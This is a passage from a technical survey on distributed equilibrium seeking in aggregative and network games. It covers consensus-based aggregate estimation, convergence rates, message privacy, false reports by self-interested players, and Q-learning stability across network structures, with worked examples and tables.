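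One example is an online market in which customers often buy certain products together, so a higher price for one product reduces sales of another. The products that customers combine change every day. A seller can still calculate its gradient from the day's sales, the number of customers and their price sensitivity, without seeing any other seller's price. If it charges 10, sells 1,200 units to 100 customers, and each customer buys one unit fewer when the price rises by 1, then its profit rises at a rate of 1,200 − 100 × 10 = 200 per unit of price, so it should raise its price.

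The learned actions are not an equilibrium of any particular round. In the example with random links, a player whose action is 20 could gain 50/(N − 1) on average if it knew the current network. This gain is 16.7 with four players and 0.5 with a hundred, compared with an equilibrium payoff of 200. Al Taha and colleagues prove more generally that, with high probability, no player could gain more than an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√N. Their bound is cautious. For a hundred players whose actions cannot exceed 30, it guarantees with 95 per cent probability only that no player could gain more than about 370, which is more than the equilibrium payoff.

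Players may also miss some rounds. If each player in the example takes part in a round with probability 1/2, a link matters only when it is active and the other player is present, so the learned action rises from 20 to 24. The 2023 algorithm divides each player's step by its probability of taking part, to make up for missed rounds. In a 2024 extension, Al Taha and colleagues drop this correction, so players do not need to know how often they take part.

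The extension also covers non-quadratic costs, provided the expected marginal costs are strongly monotone. The players then converge to the equilibrium of the game in which each minimises its expected cost. This can differ from the equilibrium on the average network, because when costs are curved, the average cost over many networks is not the same as the cost on the average network.

These results require independent draws. If the game drifts steadily in one direction, shrinking steps eventually become too small to follow it. *Contractivity of Distributed Optimization and Nash Seeking Dynamics* (Gokhale, Davydov and Bullo, 2023) gives conditions under which continuous best response and gradient dynamics are contracting, meaning that the distance between any two paths shrinks at some minimum rate. Players who follow contracting dynamics stay within a bounded distance of a moving equilibrium.

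The bound depends on the pattern of errors that shrinks most slowly. On the complete network with four players and K = 2, if a rises for everybody so that each equilibrium action increases by one unit per unit of time, players using continuous best response lag behind equilibrium by 1/3. If a instead changes so that the equilibrium actions of players 1 and 3 rise at that rate while those of players 2 and 4 fall at the same rate, every player lags by 3. Both figures hold only while all actions are positive.

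## Estimating the overall average from neighbours

In the previous section, players approximated the overall average with several exchanges per round and reached only an approximate equilibrium. One exchange per round is enough to reach the exact equilibrium if each player keeps an estimate of the average and corrects it as messages arrive.

In methods for general games, each player estimates every other player's action. Zhu and colleagues point out that this multiplies the amount of data in each message by the number of players.

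### Mix, step, correct

Jayash Koshal, Angelia Nedić and Uday Shanbhag set out the basic method in *Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games on Graphs*. Player i holds an action x_i and an estimate v_i of the average action of all N players, itself included. At the start v_i = x_i. Every player then repeats three steps:

1. **Mix.** It averages its own estimate with its neighbours' estimates, h_i = sum over j of w_ij v_j, where w_ij is the weight it gives to player j.
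2. **Step.** It moves its action to x_i − α F_i, where F_i is its marginal cost calculated as if the total were N h_i, and α is the step size. If the result lies outside its allowed range, it takes the nearest allowed action.
3. **Correct.** It adds its own change to the mixed estimate, so the new v_i is h_i + (new x_i − old x_i).

The Cournot market with three firms, a price of 70 − X and a unit cost of 10 is the reference example with a = 30 and K = 1. Each firm produces 15 in equilibrium. The firms are connected in a line, so firm 2 hears from both others, while firms 1 and 3 hear only from firm 2. The mixing weights of firms 1, 2 and 3 are (2/3, 1/3, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/3, 2/3), respectively.

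Firm i estimates the others' average as (3h_i − x_i)/2, so its marginal payoff is 30 − x_i/2 − 3h_i/2. In the first round, firm 1 mixes 6 and 12 into an estimate of 8, which gives a marginal payoff of 30 − 3 − 12 = 15. With a step size of 1, it raises its output from 6 to 21 and adds the same 15 to its estimate. The second round uses a step size of 1/2.

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
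| Starting output and estimate | 6 | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Round 1: mixed estimate | 8 | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| Marginal payoff | 15 | 6 | −3 | 6 |
| New output | 21 | 18 | 15 | 18 |
| New estimate | 23 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Round 2: mixed estimate | 21.33 | 18 | 14.67 | 18 |
| Marginal payoff | −12.5 | −6 | 0.5 | −6 |
| New output | 14.75 | 15 | 15.25 | 15 |
| New estimate | 15.08 | 15 | 14.92 | 15 |

The third step matters because the average changes while the firms are estimating it. Without this step, the estimates would settle at 12, the average of the starting outputs, and each firm would end up producing 24.

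### Why the estimates average to the truth

In every row above, the average of the estimates equals the average of the outputs, even though firm 1's estimate is 5 too high after the first round. This holds whenever the mixing weights are doubly stochastic, meaning that no weight is negative and every row and column of the weight matrix sums to 1.

To prove this, we add up the players' new estimates. Player j's old estimate appears in this sum with total weight w_1j + ... + w_Nj, which is 1 because column j sums to 1. Mixing therefore leaves the sum of the estimates unchanged. The correction step then adds the amount by which the sum of the actions changes. The two sums are equal at the start, when v_i = x_i, so they stay equal in every round.

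The columns must also sum to 1 for the estimates to reach the true average. If each firm in the line gave equal weight to its own estimate and each neighbour's, the rows would sum to 1 but the columns would sum to 5/6, 4/3 and 5/6. If the firms then held their outputs at 9, 30 and 9, their estimates would all converge to 18 instead of the true average of 16, because firm 2's estimate gets too much weight.

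An error in the starting estimates also never goes away. If firm 1 begins with an estimate 3 above its output, the estimates always average 1 more than the true average, and the firms settle at 14.25 instead of 15. A message that arrives in one direction but is lost in the other can cause the same kind of lasting error.

In this market the marginal payoffs are straight lines with the same slopes for every firm, so errors in the firms' estimates cancel out in the average, and average output moves exactly as it would if all three firms saw the true average. It reaches 15 in the second round because a step of 1/(1 + K) removes the shared error at once, as it did for damped best responses. Only the difference of 0.25 between firm 2 and each of the others remains. If the steps continue as 1/3, 1/4 and so on, that difference shrinks only about as fast as one over the square root of the number of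 rounds.

### What convergence requires

The 2016 paper proves convergence to the equilibrium under these conditions:

- Each player's actions form a closed, bounded interval (or, for several numbers, a closed, bounded convex set), and its cost is convex in its own action.
- The marginal costs are strictly monotone. This is strong monotonicity without the constant c, so the sum in the definition only has to be positive.
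- An error in the estimated total changes a player's marginal cost by at most a fixed multiple of that error.
- Links work in both directions and may change from round to round, but the links of any Q successive rounds together connect everybody.
- The weights are doubly stochastic, and those on active links never fall below some δ > 0.
- The step sizes never increase and, as in the previous section, have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. Steps of 1/k^b in round k qualify if b is above 0.5 and at most 1.

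The proof tracks the squared distance between the players' actions and the equilibrium. In each round, monotonicity reduces this distance by an amount proportional to α. Two other terms can increase it, one proportional to α² and the other to α times the error in the estimates.

That error consists of old disagreement, which fades by a fixed factor each round, and new disagreement, which each move creates in proportion to its step size. As the steps shrink, so does the error, and the two harmful terms have a finite sum over all rounds. The steps in the helpful term add up to infinity, so its total can stay finite only if the players get arbitrarily close to the equilibrium.

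The fixed factor in the proof is (1 − δ/(4N²))^(1/Q). For the three firms it is 0.991, whereas the disagreement between firms 1 and 3 falls to 2/3 of its size each time they mix. The bound correctly shows that sparser contact slows learning, but it is a poor guide to how many rounds a real network needs.

In simulations, 20 or 50 firms produced and sold at ten locations, and a new random network with very few links connected them in each round. The error is the largest mistake in any production or sales figure, as a share of the largest equilibrium figure. With 20 firms, the error was below 0.01 per cent after 5,000 rounds. With 50 firms, it was 8.4 per cent after 5,000 rounds and 0.27 per cent after 10,000. When all 50 firms heard from each other in every round, it was 0.006 per cent after 5,000 rounds.

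### Meeting in pairs

The synchronous method needs all players to act in the same round and use the same step-size schedule. The gossip variant in the same paper drops both requirements. Each player wakes at random times and contacts a random neighbour. The two average their estimates, each take a gradient step, and then correct their estimates, while the other players do nothing. A player's step size is one divided by the number of updates it has made so far, so nobody needs to know the round number.

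If firms 1 and 2 meet first, mixing brings both their estimates to 9. Firm 1's marginal payoff is 13.5 and firm 2's is 10.5, so their outputs rise by these amounts to 19.5 and 22.5, and their estimates rise by the same amounts to 22.5 and 19.5. Firm 3's output and estimate both stay at 18. The outputs and the estimates each add up to 60, because averaging two numbers does not change their sum. If the network is fixed and connected and the game meets the same conditions, the players converge to the equilibrium with probability one.

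The table shows how many meetings 20 players needed to agree on the aggregate to within 0.001.

| Network | Meetings | Updates per player, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 48,818 | 4,882 |
| Grid, five players per row | 17,950 | 1,795 |
| One central player linked to all others | 8,324 | 832 |
| Everyone linked | 5,842 | 584 |

The network with a central player did far better than the grid, although most of its players have few links. The central player takes part in so many meetings that its estimate is nearly always up to date. On the line of three firms, firm 2 is the only neighbour of the other two, so it takes part in every meeting.

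The paper also tests fixed steps in the gossip variant, for which it proves only that the players end up near the equilibrium. The proof of exact convergence relies on shrinking steps, but these slow the players down. On a ring of 50 firms, the error after 100,000 meetings was 76 per cent with shrinking steps and 17 per cent with fixed ones.

### Fixed steps and a linear rate

An algorithm converges at a linear rate if the distance to the equilibrium eventually falls by at least a fixed factor each round. Shrinking step sizes cannot achieve this in general, because the players move less and less in later rounds.

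In the line of three firms, with a fixed step of 1/2, the gap between firm 1 and the equilibrium falls by a twelfth in each round after the first. After 100 rounds it is about 0.0003, compared with about 0.06 for steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The next table gives the factor that multiplies the difference between firms 1 and 3 in each round, once early effects have died out.

| Fixed step | If firms saw the true average | With estimates |
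|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.917 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.906 |

When the steps are small, the estimates keep up with the outputs, so having to estimate the average barely slows convergence. Once the steps are large, convergence is limited by the speed of communication, and increasing them further hardly helps.

Zhu and colleagues were the first to prove a linear rate for a method in which players exchange only estimates of the aggregate. They keep the three steps above but fix α and add a second constant, β. Each player moves only a fraction β of the way to where its gradient step would take it. With β = 1 and shrinking α, this is the 2016 algorithm. The proof tracks the players' distance from the equilibrium and the disagreement among their estimates. The next value of each quantity is at most a weighted sum of the current values of both, so both shrink if the weights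 are small enough.

For the three firms, the guarantee requires β below 0.04 and α below 0.05, but α = 1/2 with β = 1 also works. In a simulation with 20 firms, Zhu and colleagues found that β hardly mattered. With α tuned separately for each β, the distance from equilibrium after 200 rounds was 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ for β = 0.9 and 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ for β = 1.

A second method treats the problem as two processes that run at different speeds. In *Tracking-Based Distributed Equilibrium Seeking for Aggregative Games*, Carnevale, Fabiani and colleagues (2022) have each player keep a variable z_i, which starts at zero and tracks the gap between the average and the player's own contribution to it. The player adds its own contribution to z_i to get the same kind of estimate of the average as before. Players again move only part of the way along each gradient step, and the fraction they move sets the speed of the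 slow process.

The argument then has three parts. First, if the actions are fixed, the error in the estimates of the average shrinks by a fixed factor each round. Second, if the estimates are always correct, the actions' distance from the equilibrium shrinks by a fixed factor each round. Third, if the actions change slowly enough, the combined process also converges at a linear rate. Carnevale, Fabiani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distributed equilibrium seeking in aggregative games* that the partial step allows this with constant parameters, because it can slow the actions as much as necessary while keeping them within their allowed ranges. The theorem shows only that small enough values exist, so a user still has to find them by trial.

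Their aggregate need not be a plain average. In the 2025 paper, electric cars that share a power grid choose how much power to draw in each hour. The aggregate is a list of voltages, one for each connection point and hour, and a car affects each voltage by an amount that depends on where it plugs in. Each player needs to know only its own effect on the aggregate.

A second algorithm from 2022 handles limits on combined use. Each player also tracks how far combined use is from the limit, and keeps its own copy of a penalty for exceeding it, which it averages with its neighbours' copies. The method converges at a linear rate, but it does not include limits on individual players, so it could not by itself keep a firm's output from going below zero.

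### What each method asks of the network

| Method | Step size | Marginal costs | Communication network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, 2016 | Shrinking | Strictly monotone | Two-way links that may change, connected over every Q rounds |
| Gossip, 2016 | Shrinking, set by each player | Strictly monotone | Two-way links, fixed and connected |
| Zhu and colleagues | Fixed | Strongly monotone | Two-way links, fixed and connected |
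| Carnevale and colleagues | Fixed | Strongly monotone | One-way links allowed, fixed, with a path from every player to every other |
| Liu and Huang | Continuous time | Strongly monotone | One-way links allowed, may switch, connected over every period of some fixed length |

*Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Constrained Aggregative Games* (Liu and Huang, 2025) allows the network to be disconnected at every moment. The players adjust continuously and approach the equilibrium exponentially, which is the continuous-time version of a linear rate.

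One-way links make the weights harder to choose. Every method in the table needs weights that keep the average of the players' estimates equal to the true average. With two-way links, two neighbours can agree on a common weight, and each gives the rest to its own estimate. With one-way links, the total weight a player gives to what it hears must equal the total weight others give to what it sends, even though those others may be unable to reply. Liu and Huang call this requirement weight balance, and it must hold for every player at every moment.

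### Rounds against computing time

Carnevale and colleagues compared their 2022 algorithm with two others on a problem where ten electricity users plan 24 hours of consumption and pay a price that rises with average demand. One was the filtered best-response method from the previous section, with 20 message exchanges before each response and 20 after. The other was a proximal method, in which each player solves a small optimisation problem every round, with a penalty for moving far from its current plan.

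| Method | Mean computing time per round |
|---|---|
| Tracking with gradient steps | 0.0008 s |
| Filtered best response | 0.064 s |
| Proximal | 0.077 s |

Over 25 random trials, tracking came closer to the equilibrium than filtered best response and needed fewer exchanges. It needed more exchanges than the proximal method, but each of its rounds took about a hundredth of the computing time. Which of these two is better depends on the equipment. If a message takes a tenth of a second to arrive, computing time hardly matters and the proximal method is better. The computing times come from a general-purpose solver in Matlab, and a solver written for this problem would narrow the difference between them.

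### What the messages give away

The first message a player sends is its own action, since v_i = x_i at the start. Later messages also reveal private information, and one round of updating can be enough to reveal a player's cost. In the example above, firm 2 receives an estimate of 6 from firm 1 in the first round and 23 in the second. Firm 2 knows what it sent firm 1, so it can work out that firm 1's mixed estimate was 8 and that firm 1 then raised its output by 15. If it also knows the step size and the payoff formula, it can solve a − 3 − 12 = 15, which gives a = 30 and hence firm 1's unit cost of 10.

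Most remedies aim at differential privacy. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, after one player's cost function is replaced, the probability of any set of messages is at most e^ε times its old value, plus δ. When ε and δ are small, someone who reads every message cannot tell with confidence which cost function the player has.

Adding random noise to each message achieves this, but has drawbacks that depend on where the noise is added. *Privacy Guarantee for Nash Equilibrium Computation of Aggregative Games* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, the first of this kind for aggregative games, in which players mix the noisy messages directly into their estimates. The noise then enters the sum of the estimates and stays there. The method also shrinks its steps by a constant factor each round, which limits both how much the messages reveal and how far the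 players can move.

The steps 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on add up to 1, so even if the three firms saw the true average and nobody added noise, 12 per cent of their shared starting error and 60 per cent of the differences between them would never disappear.

Wang and Nedić published a way around this in 2024. Players add noise to their messages but give their neighbours' messages less and less weight over time. The weights shrink slowly enough for information to keep spreading, but fast enough for the total effect of the noise to stay finite. The gradient steps shrink even faster. Each player also compares its neighbours' noisy messages with its own noisy message instead of its private estimate. The sender therefore subtracts from its own estimate any error its message adds to its neighbours' estimates, so the average of the estimates stays correct. The players converge to the exact equilibrium.

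*Dual Privacy Guarantees for Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Aggregative Games* replaces the noise with random rounding and random timing. With a rounding interval of 15, a player whose estimate is 50 sends 45 with probability 2/3 and 60 with probability 1/3, so the message is 50 on average. A player is more likely to send a message the further its estimate has moved since its last message. In a simulation of five electricity users, each sent messages in 7 to 9 per cent of rounds. The users kept approaching the equilibrium, while the earliest noise method stopped improving after about 200 rounds.

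The privacy in that simulation is weaker than the reported δ = 0.046 suggests. That value is for round 1,500 alone, and by the paper's formula δ is larger in every earlier round. To cover a whole run, the paper adds up the δ values of all the rounds. Their sum is far above 1, and a δ of 1 or more gives no privacy guarantee. The theorem keeps the sum below 1 for any number of rounds, but only with coarser rounding and timing that depends less on the estimate.

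Methods that reach the exact equilibrium are more accurate than earlier private methods, but they protect less. Their privacy guarantee, which follows Wang and Nedić's approach, covers only pairs of cost functions that behave identically near the equilibrium. If firm 1's unit cost were 12 instead of 10, the firms would settle at different outputs, so the guarantee does not protect the cost that firm 2 worked out above. This limit is hard to avoid, because if the estimates converge to the true average, an observer who collects enough messages can learn that average, and with it something about any cost that shifts it.

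Cheng and colleagues also object that differential privacy can understate leaks when players' data are related. Suppose a hundred firms buy from one supplier and have the same unit cost. A guarantee with ε = 0.1 means that changing one firm's cost multiplies the probability of any set of messages by at most 1.11. But if the supplier raises its price, all hundred costs change, and the factor can be as large as e^10, or about 22,000, so an observer can learn the common cost without learning much from any one firm.

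They propose to measure pointwise maximal leakage instead. This is how much the messages can improve the best guess of any adversary, whatever it is trying to guess, when the distribution of cost functions is known. For the data of all players together, their bound is tighter than the one from differential privacy. For a single player, they construct related data for which the true leak exceeds the differential privacy guarantee. The measure requires that distribution, which competing firms may not know.

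### Neighbours who send false values

All these methods assume that players follow the rules, but a self-interested player can gain by breaking them. Suppose firm 3 in the line ignores its estimate and always tells firm 2 that the average is 17. Firms 1 and 2 keep mixing until their estimates reach 17, and each then chooses an output of 9. Firm 3's best response is to produce 21. The true average is 13, and firm 3 earns 441 instead of the 225 it earns in the honest equilibrium.

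Firm 2 cannot detect the lie from the messages once they have settled, because all three firms report 17. It would need outside evidence, such as the market price, but a firm that sees the price can work out the total and does not need estimates.

Smaller lies can do more damage if they add up. If firm 3 follows the algorithm but adds 0.3 to every message, firm 2 gives these messages a weight of 1/3, so the sum of the estimates rises by 0.1 per round. After about 600 rounds the estimates are 20 too high and no firm produces anything. The method is exact because mixing never changes the sum, but for the same reason mixing never removes an error. Random rounding and silence make such a lie harder to notice, since honest messages are also off by several units most of the time.

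In distributed averaging, players commonly defend against false reports by discarding the highest and lowest values they receive. Suppose five firms all hear one another, four report 8, 10, 12 and 14, and a liar reports 40. The plain average is 16.8, while the average without the extremes is 12, much nearer to the honest firms' average of 11. But if the fifth firm honestly reports 26, the true average is 14 and the trimmed average is still 12. Trimming breaks the balance of the weights, so the firms are no longer guaranteed to reach the exact equilibrium, even when nobody lies.

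It also needs a network with enough links. Firm 1 in the line hears only from firm 2, so if it discards the extremes, only its own estimate is left.

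## Learning from one's own payoffs

Most of the learning rules so far require a player to know its payoff formula and to observe or estimate the aggregate. Some agents can do neither. For example, a program that sends data over one of two links may learn only how long its own data took to arrive, not how many others used the same link or how delay depends on traffic. Such an agent can still try its actions and keep a score for each. This works only for a finite list of actions, so suppose each firm in the five-firm market can produce either 10 or 14.

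### Scores and choices

In Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, an agent keeps a score Q_s for each action s. Each time it takes action s, it updates the score:

new Q_s = (1 − α) Q_s + α × payoff received.

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. The score is an average of the payoffs that the action has brought, with recent ones counting more. The agent then draws its next action at random, and takes action s with probability

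p_s = exp(Q_s/T) / (the sum of exp(Q_j/T) over all actions j).

This is the Boltzmann rule, and T is the exploration rate. If T is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the action with the highest score. If T is very large, it takes all actions about equally often.

Suppose a firm has a score of 40 for producing 10 and a score of 30 for producing 14, with T = 8 and α = 0.1. It is exp(10/8) ≈ 3.5 times as likely to produce 10 as 14, so it produces 10 with probability 78 per cent. If it produces 14 while the other firms produce 10, its payoff is 42. The score for 14 then rises to 31.2, and the probability of producing 10 next time falls to 75 per cent. The firm never finds out a, K or what its rivals produced. Its rivals are also learning, so the payoff it gets from each output keeps changing.

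Theorists usually study a smoother version. In each round, the agent updates the scores of all its actions, using the average payoff r_s that each action would bring given the other agents' current probabilities. If α is small, the probabilities then change almost continuously, according to

(rate of change of p_s)/p_s = (r_s − average payoff) − T (ln p_s − average of ln p),

where both averages weight the actions by their probabilities. The first bracket makes actions that pay better than average more common. The second pulls the probabilities back towards equality, and the pull is stronger when T is larger. With two actions, the equation becomes simpler. If L = ln(p_1/p_2), then L changes at the rate r_1 − r_2 − TL.

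An agent that learns by trial does not fully fit this description, because it updates an action's score only when it takes that action. Scores for rare actions therefore lag behind unless the agent uses larger update steps for them. Convergence results for such agents are much weaker. According to *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025), researchers have proved that individual Q-learning converges to a Nash equilibrium only for two-player zero-sum games and some two-player games in which both players receive the same payoff. The convergence results below are for the smooth version.

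### Quantal response equilibrium

The smooth version comes to rest when every agent's probabilities satisfy

p_s = exp(r_s/T) / (the sum of exp(r_j/T) over all actions j),

where the payoffs r_s are those that result from everyone else's probabilities. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced this idea in 1995 and called it a quantal response equilibrium. The formula is the Boltzmann rule with true average payoffs in place of scores. As T falls to zero, quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

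A quantal response equilibrium is also the Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which each agent receives a bonus of −T times the average of ln p. The bonus is zero for an agent that always takes the same action and largest for one that plays all its actions with equal probability.

In the market, a firm earns more by producing 10 than by producing 14 whatever its rivals do, so the only Nash equilibrium has every firm producing 10 and earning 50. The table gives the quantal response equilibrium for several exploration rates.

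| T | Chance of producing 14 | Average output | Average payoff | Gain to one firm from always producing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4% | 10.06 | 48.7 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 16% | 10.65 | 34.9 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 35% | 11.41 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 44% | 11.78 | 4.5 | 9.9 |

Most of the loss comes from the other firms' exploration. At T = 32, a firm that stopped exploring would raise its payoff only from 14.9 to 21.7, because its four rivals would still flood the market in a third of the rounds.

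### Adding up the neighbours' strategies

Much of the research on this kind of learning uses games in which an agent plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour and adds up the payoffs. Let A_sj be what an agent receives from one neighbour when it chooses action s and the neighbour chooses j. If the agent has the same payoff matrix A against every neighbour, its average payoff from action s is

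r_s = sum over j of A_sj z_j,

where z_j is the sum of the neighbours' probabilities of choosing j. The game is therefore aggregative, and the neighbour aggregate is a list with one entry per action, the number of neighbours expected to choose it. The five-firm market has this form too, because each rival that produces x_j lowers firm i's payoff by x_i x_j/2.

The aggregate needs more entries if an agent has different matrices against different neighbours. In some of the games below, every link joins a player with matrix A to a player with matrix B, and an agent may have A on some of its links and B on others. Its aggregate then consists of two lists, one for the links where it has A and one for the links where it has B. If every link has its own pair of matrices, the game may not be aggregative.

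### Does learning break down as agents are added?

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, drew all of a game's payoffs at random and let the players learn by a rule that reduces to the smooth version above. In one game with three players and 20 actions each, play settled into a cycle at one setting of the players' memory and became chaotic when memory was slightly longer. With a much longer memory, the probability of an action could vary over time by a factor of up to 10^20. For games with many actions, they calculated that the range of settings in which play always converges to a single point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

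Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, proved that smooth Q-learning converges in any game if the exploration rate T exceeds δ(N − 1). Here δ is the most that one agent's switch of action can change the payoff of any action of another agent. The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of agents N grows, so it seemed to support the 2018 finding.

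Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, replaced the number of agents with properties of the interaction network. For games played with neighbours, they proved that smooth Q-learning converges to the only quantal response equilibrium, from any start, if every agent's exploration rate meets one of these conditions:

- **C1:** T_k > δ_k × (agent k's number of neighbours), where δ_k is the most that one neighbour's switch can change the payoff of any of agent k's actions.
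- **C2:** T_k > ½ σ_I × (the largest number of neighbours that any agent has).
- **C3:** T_k > ½ σ_I × (the spectral norm of G), if every link carries the same two-player game.

The intensity of identical interests, σ_I, measures how closely the interests of linked players align. It is the largest spectral norm, over all links, of the sum of one player's payoff matrix and the transpose of the other's. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, the two matrices cancel and σ_I is zero, so any positive exploration rate makes the quantal response equilibrium unique. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) uses this kind of uniqueness in games whose state changes over time, with the quantal response equilibrium as an intermediate target for reaching an approximate Nash equilibrium.

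The proof of C2 and C3 compares the curvature of an agent's payoff in its own strategy with its neighbours' influence, as the earlier tests for a single equilibrium do. Payoffs from pairwise games are linear in an agent's own probabilities, so they have no curvature, but the exploration bonus in the modified game adds curvature of at least T. If this exceeds the neighbours' influence through the network, the modified game is strongly monotone and has one equilibrium.

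These conditions and the 2018 result are about different games. Sanders and colleagues drew a separate random payoff for every combination of all the players' actions, so the influence of one player on another depends on what everybody else does. An action's average payoff in such a game is taken over all combinations of the other players' actions, so the differences between actions shrink as players join. To keep these differences relevant, Sanders and colleagues multiplied the sharpness of choice by the square root of the number of combinations. With ten actions each, this factor is about 3 for two players and 100 for five. We can therefore infer little from their result about agents who add up payoffs from a few neighbours at a fixed T.

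### A coordination game

Suppose each agent chooses one of two file formats and receives 1 for every neighbour that chooses the same one. Both players on a link then have the identity matrix as their payoff matrix. The sum of the two matrices has a spectral norm of 2, so σ_I = 2 and C2 requires T to exceed the largest number of neighbours. T must therefore be above 2 on a ring and above 49 in a network of 50 agents who are all linked.

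To see how much exploration the agents really need, suppose that each has d neighbours and that everyone chooses the first format with probability p. The first format then pays dp and the second d(1 − p). At a quantal response equilibrium,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = d(2p − 1)/T.

If we write m = 2p − 1, this becomes

m = tanh(dm/(2T)),

which is the equation of Brock and Durlauf with J = d/2 and h = 0. As before, the even split (m = 0) is the only solution unless J/T is above 1, which here means that T is below d/2. Uniqueness among these symmetric states is therefore lost at T = 1 on the ring and at T = 24.5 among 50 fully linked agents, half the values that C2 gives.

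A similar calculation works on networks where agents have different numbers of neighbours. Let agent k choose the first format with probability ½ + e_k, where e_k is small. Its payoff from the first format exceeds that from the second by 2 times the sum of its neighbours' e_j, and L is approximately 4e_k. L therefore changes at the rate

2 × (sum of neighbours' e_j) − 4T e_k.

If the deviations form an eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue λ of G, those of agent k's neighbours sum to λe_k, and all the deviations grow when T is below λ/2. When G is symmetric, λ is its spectral norm. The table gives the exploration rates each condition requires for 50 agents.

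| Network of 50 agents | C1 | C2 | C3 | Even split becomes unstable below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Star | 49 for the centre, 1 for the others | 49 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Everyone linked | 49 | 49 | 49 | 24.5 |

C3 is twice the last column on every network. This is because an agent's probabilities must add up to 1, so when one rises another must fall, which makes the bonus curve at a rate of at least 2T instead of T. With this correction, the proof works in any game with half the exploration that C2 and C3 require. In the coordination game, the halved C3 is exact, since there is one equilibrium above it and the even split is unstable below it. C3 also holds when links carry different games, because the spectral norm of a block matrix is at most the norm of the matrix of its blocks' norms.

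In other games, the conditions can be much further from necessary. In the five-firm market, one rival's switch from 10 to 14 lowers the payoff from producing 14 by 28. With four rivals, C1 requires T to be above 112, and at that level firms would produce 14 in about 45 per cent of rounds. But producing 10 always pays more, so smooth learners settle at any positive T. C1 counts the whole effect of a rival's switch on a payoff, including the part that lowers both of the firm's payoffs equally and so doesn't affect its choice.

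### Dividing payoffs by the number of neighbours

In the coordination game, the need for exploration grows with the number of neighbours because the payoffs are sums. Suppose instead that each agent receives the share of its neighbours that choose the same format, so that payoffs depend on the average. On a network where everyone has d neighbours, each matrix is divided by d, σ_I falls to 2/d, and C2 becomes

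T > ½ × (2/d) × d = 1.

The equation for the symmetric states becomes m = tanh(m/(2T)), which has more than one solution when T falls below 1/2, whether agents have two neighbours or 49. When agents have different numbers of neighbours, C1 still requires only T > 1, because an agent with d_k neighbours sees its payoff change by 1/d_k when one of them switches.

Dividing all payoffs by d has the same effect on choices as multiplying T by d. The finding that sparse networks need less exploration therefore depends on summing payoffs over neighbours rather than averaging them. A designer who can rescale the payoffs that agents learn from, as is common in machine learning, can get the same stability on a dense network. But an agent whose real payoffs add up, such as a driver delayed by every other car, would have to ignore small differences in those payoffs to reach that stability.

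### Random networks and 200 agents

Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, extended these conditions to networks formed at random. In the simplest model, named after the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, each pair of agents is linked with the same probability, independently of other pairs. If an agent expects to have c neighbours, then with probability at least 1 − ε the spectral norm of G is at most

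c + √(2c ln(2N/ε)) + ⅔ ln(2N/ε).

The paper's version is slightly tighter. For fixed c, the bound grows only with the logarithm of N. With c = 10 and a probability of 95 per cent, the bound is 29 for 200 agents and 36 for 20,000.

The paper's theorems require T to exceed this bound but omit the factor σ_I, which appears in the lemma behind them. The factor is necessary because doubling all payoffs doubles the exploration agents need. The lemma requires T to be above σ_I times the spectral norm, which is twice as strict as C3. For the coordination game with 200 agents and c = 10, it guarantees convergence for T above about 59. The spectral norm of such a network is usually about 11, so T = 5.5 is normally enough.

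A second model, the stochastic block model, divides agents into communities and links them with one probability within a community and another between communities. The bound has the same form, but c is now the largest expected number of neighbours for an agent in any community.

Both teams also used simulations to look for the smallest exploration rate at which learning settles. In 2024, Hussain and colleagues used two games that resemble rock-paper-scissors, with three actions each. The Shapley game is the one in which Lloyd Shapley showed that fictitious play can fail to converge, and the Sato game is a near-zero-sum game in which learning can be chaotic. The team placed the agents on a ring, a star or a fully linked network, and ran each setting from ten starting points. They counted a run as converged if no probability varied by more than about 0.001% of its value over the last 2,500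 rounds. On the ring, the required exploration rate T did not depend on the number of agents. On the fully linked network it rose in proportion to that number, and the result for the star was in between.

Leonte and colleagues ran 50 simulations per setting on random networks, each for 4,000 rounds with α = 0.1. In the Sato game, when each pair of agents was linked with probability 5 per cent, all runs converged at exploration rates below 2, even with more than 150 agents. At 75 per cent, learning could fail with as few as 25 agents. Learning also converged on some sparse networks of 200 agents, which they contrast with the 2018 study, where learning at low exploration rates failed with as few as five players. They found the same trend in a game that their theorems do not cover, with different payoffs on every link.

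In a further test with 200 agents in five communities, learning settled at lower exploration rates in the communities with fewer internal links. Agents in these communities may therefore not need the rate that the densest community requires.

These simulations support the link between density and stability, but they give less evidence about whether large groups can learn anything useful. In the Shapley and Sato games, an agent whose neighbours choose each action a third of the time earns the same from all three actions. Choosing uniformly at random is therefore a quantal response equilibrium at every T, so whenever the equilibrium is unique, it is this one. The 200 agents in the Sato game that met the theoretical condition had converged to this equilibrium. It is also a Nash equilibrium of that game, but agents that ignored their payoffs would reach it too.

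The simulated agents also learned from average payoffs for all their actions, as in the smooth version, not from single trials. The theorems assume continuous time and may not apply when agents learn in large fixed steps. In the two-road example, drivers with large steps behaved chaotically, although they would converge in continuous time. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* finds chaos even among learners whose interests are strongly aligned.

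### What exploration costs

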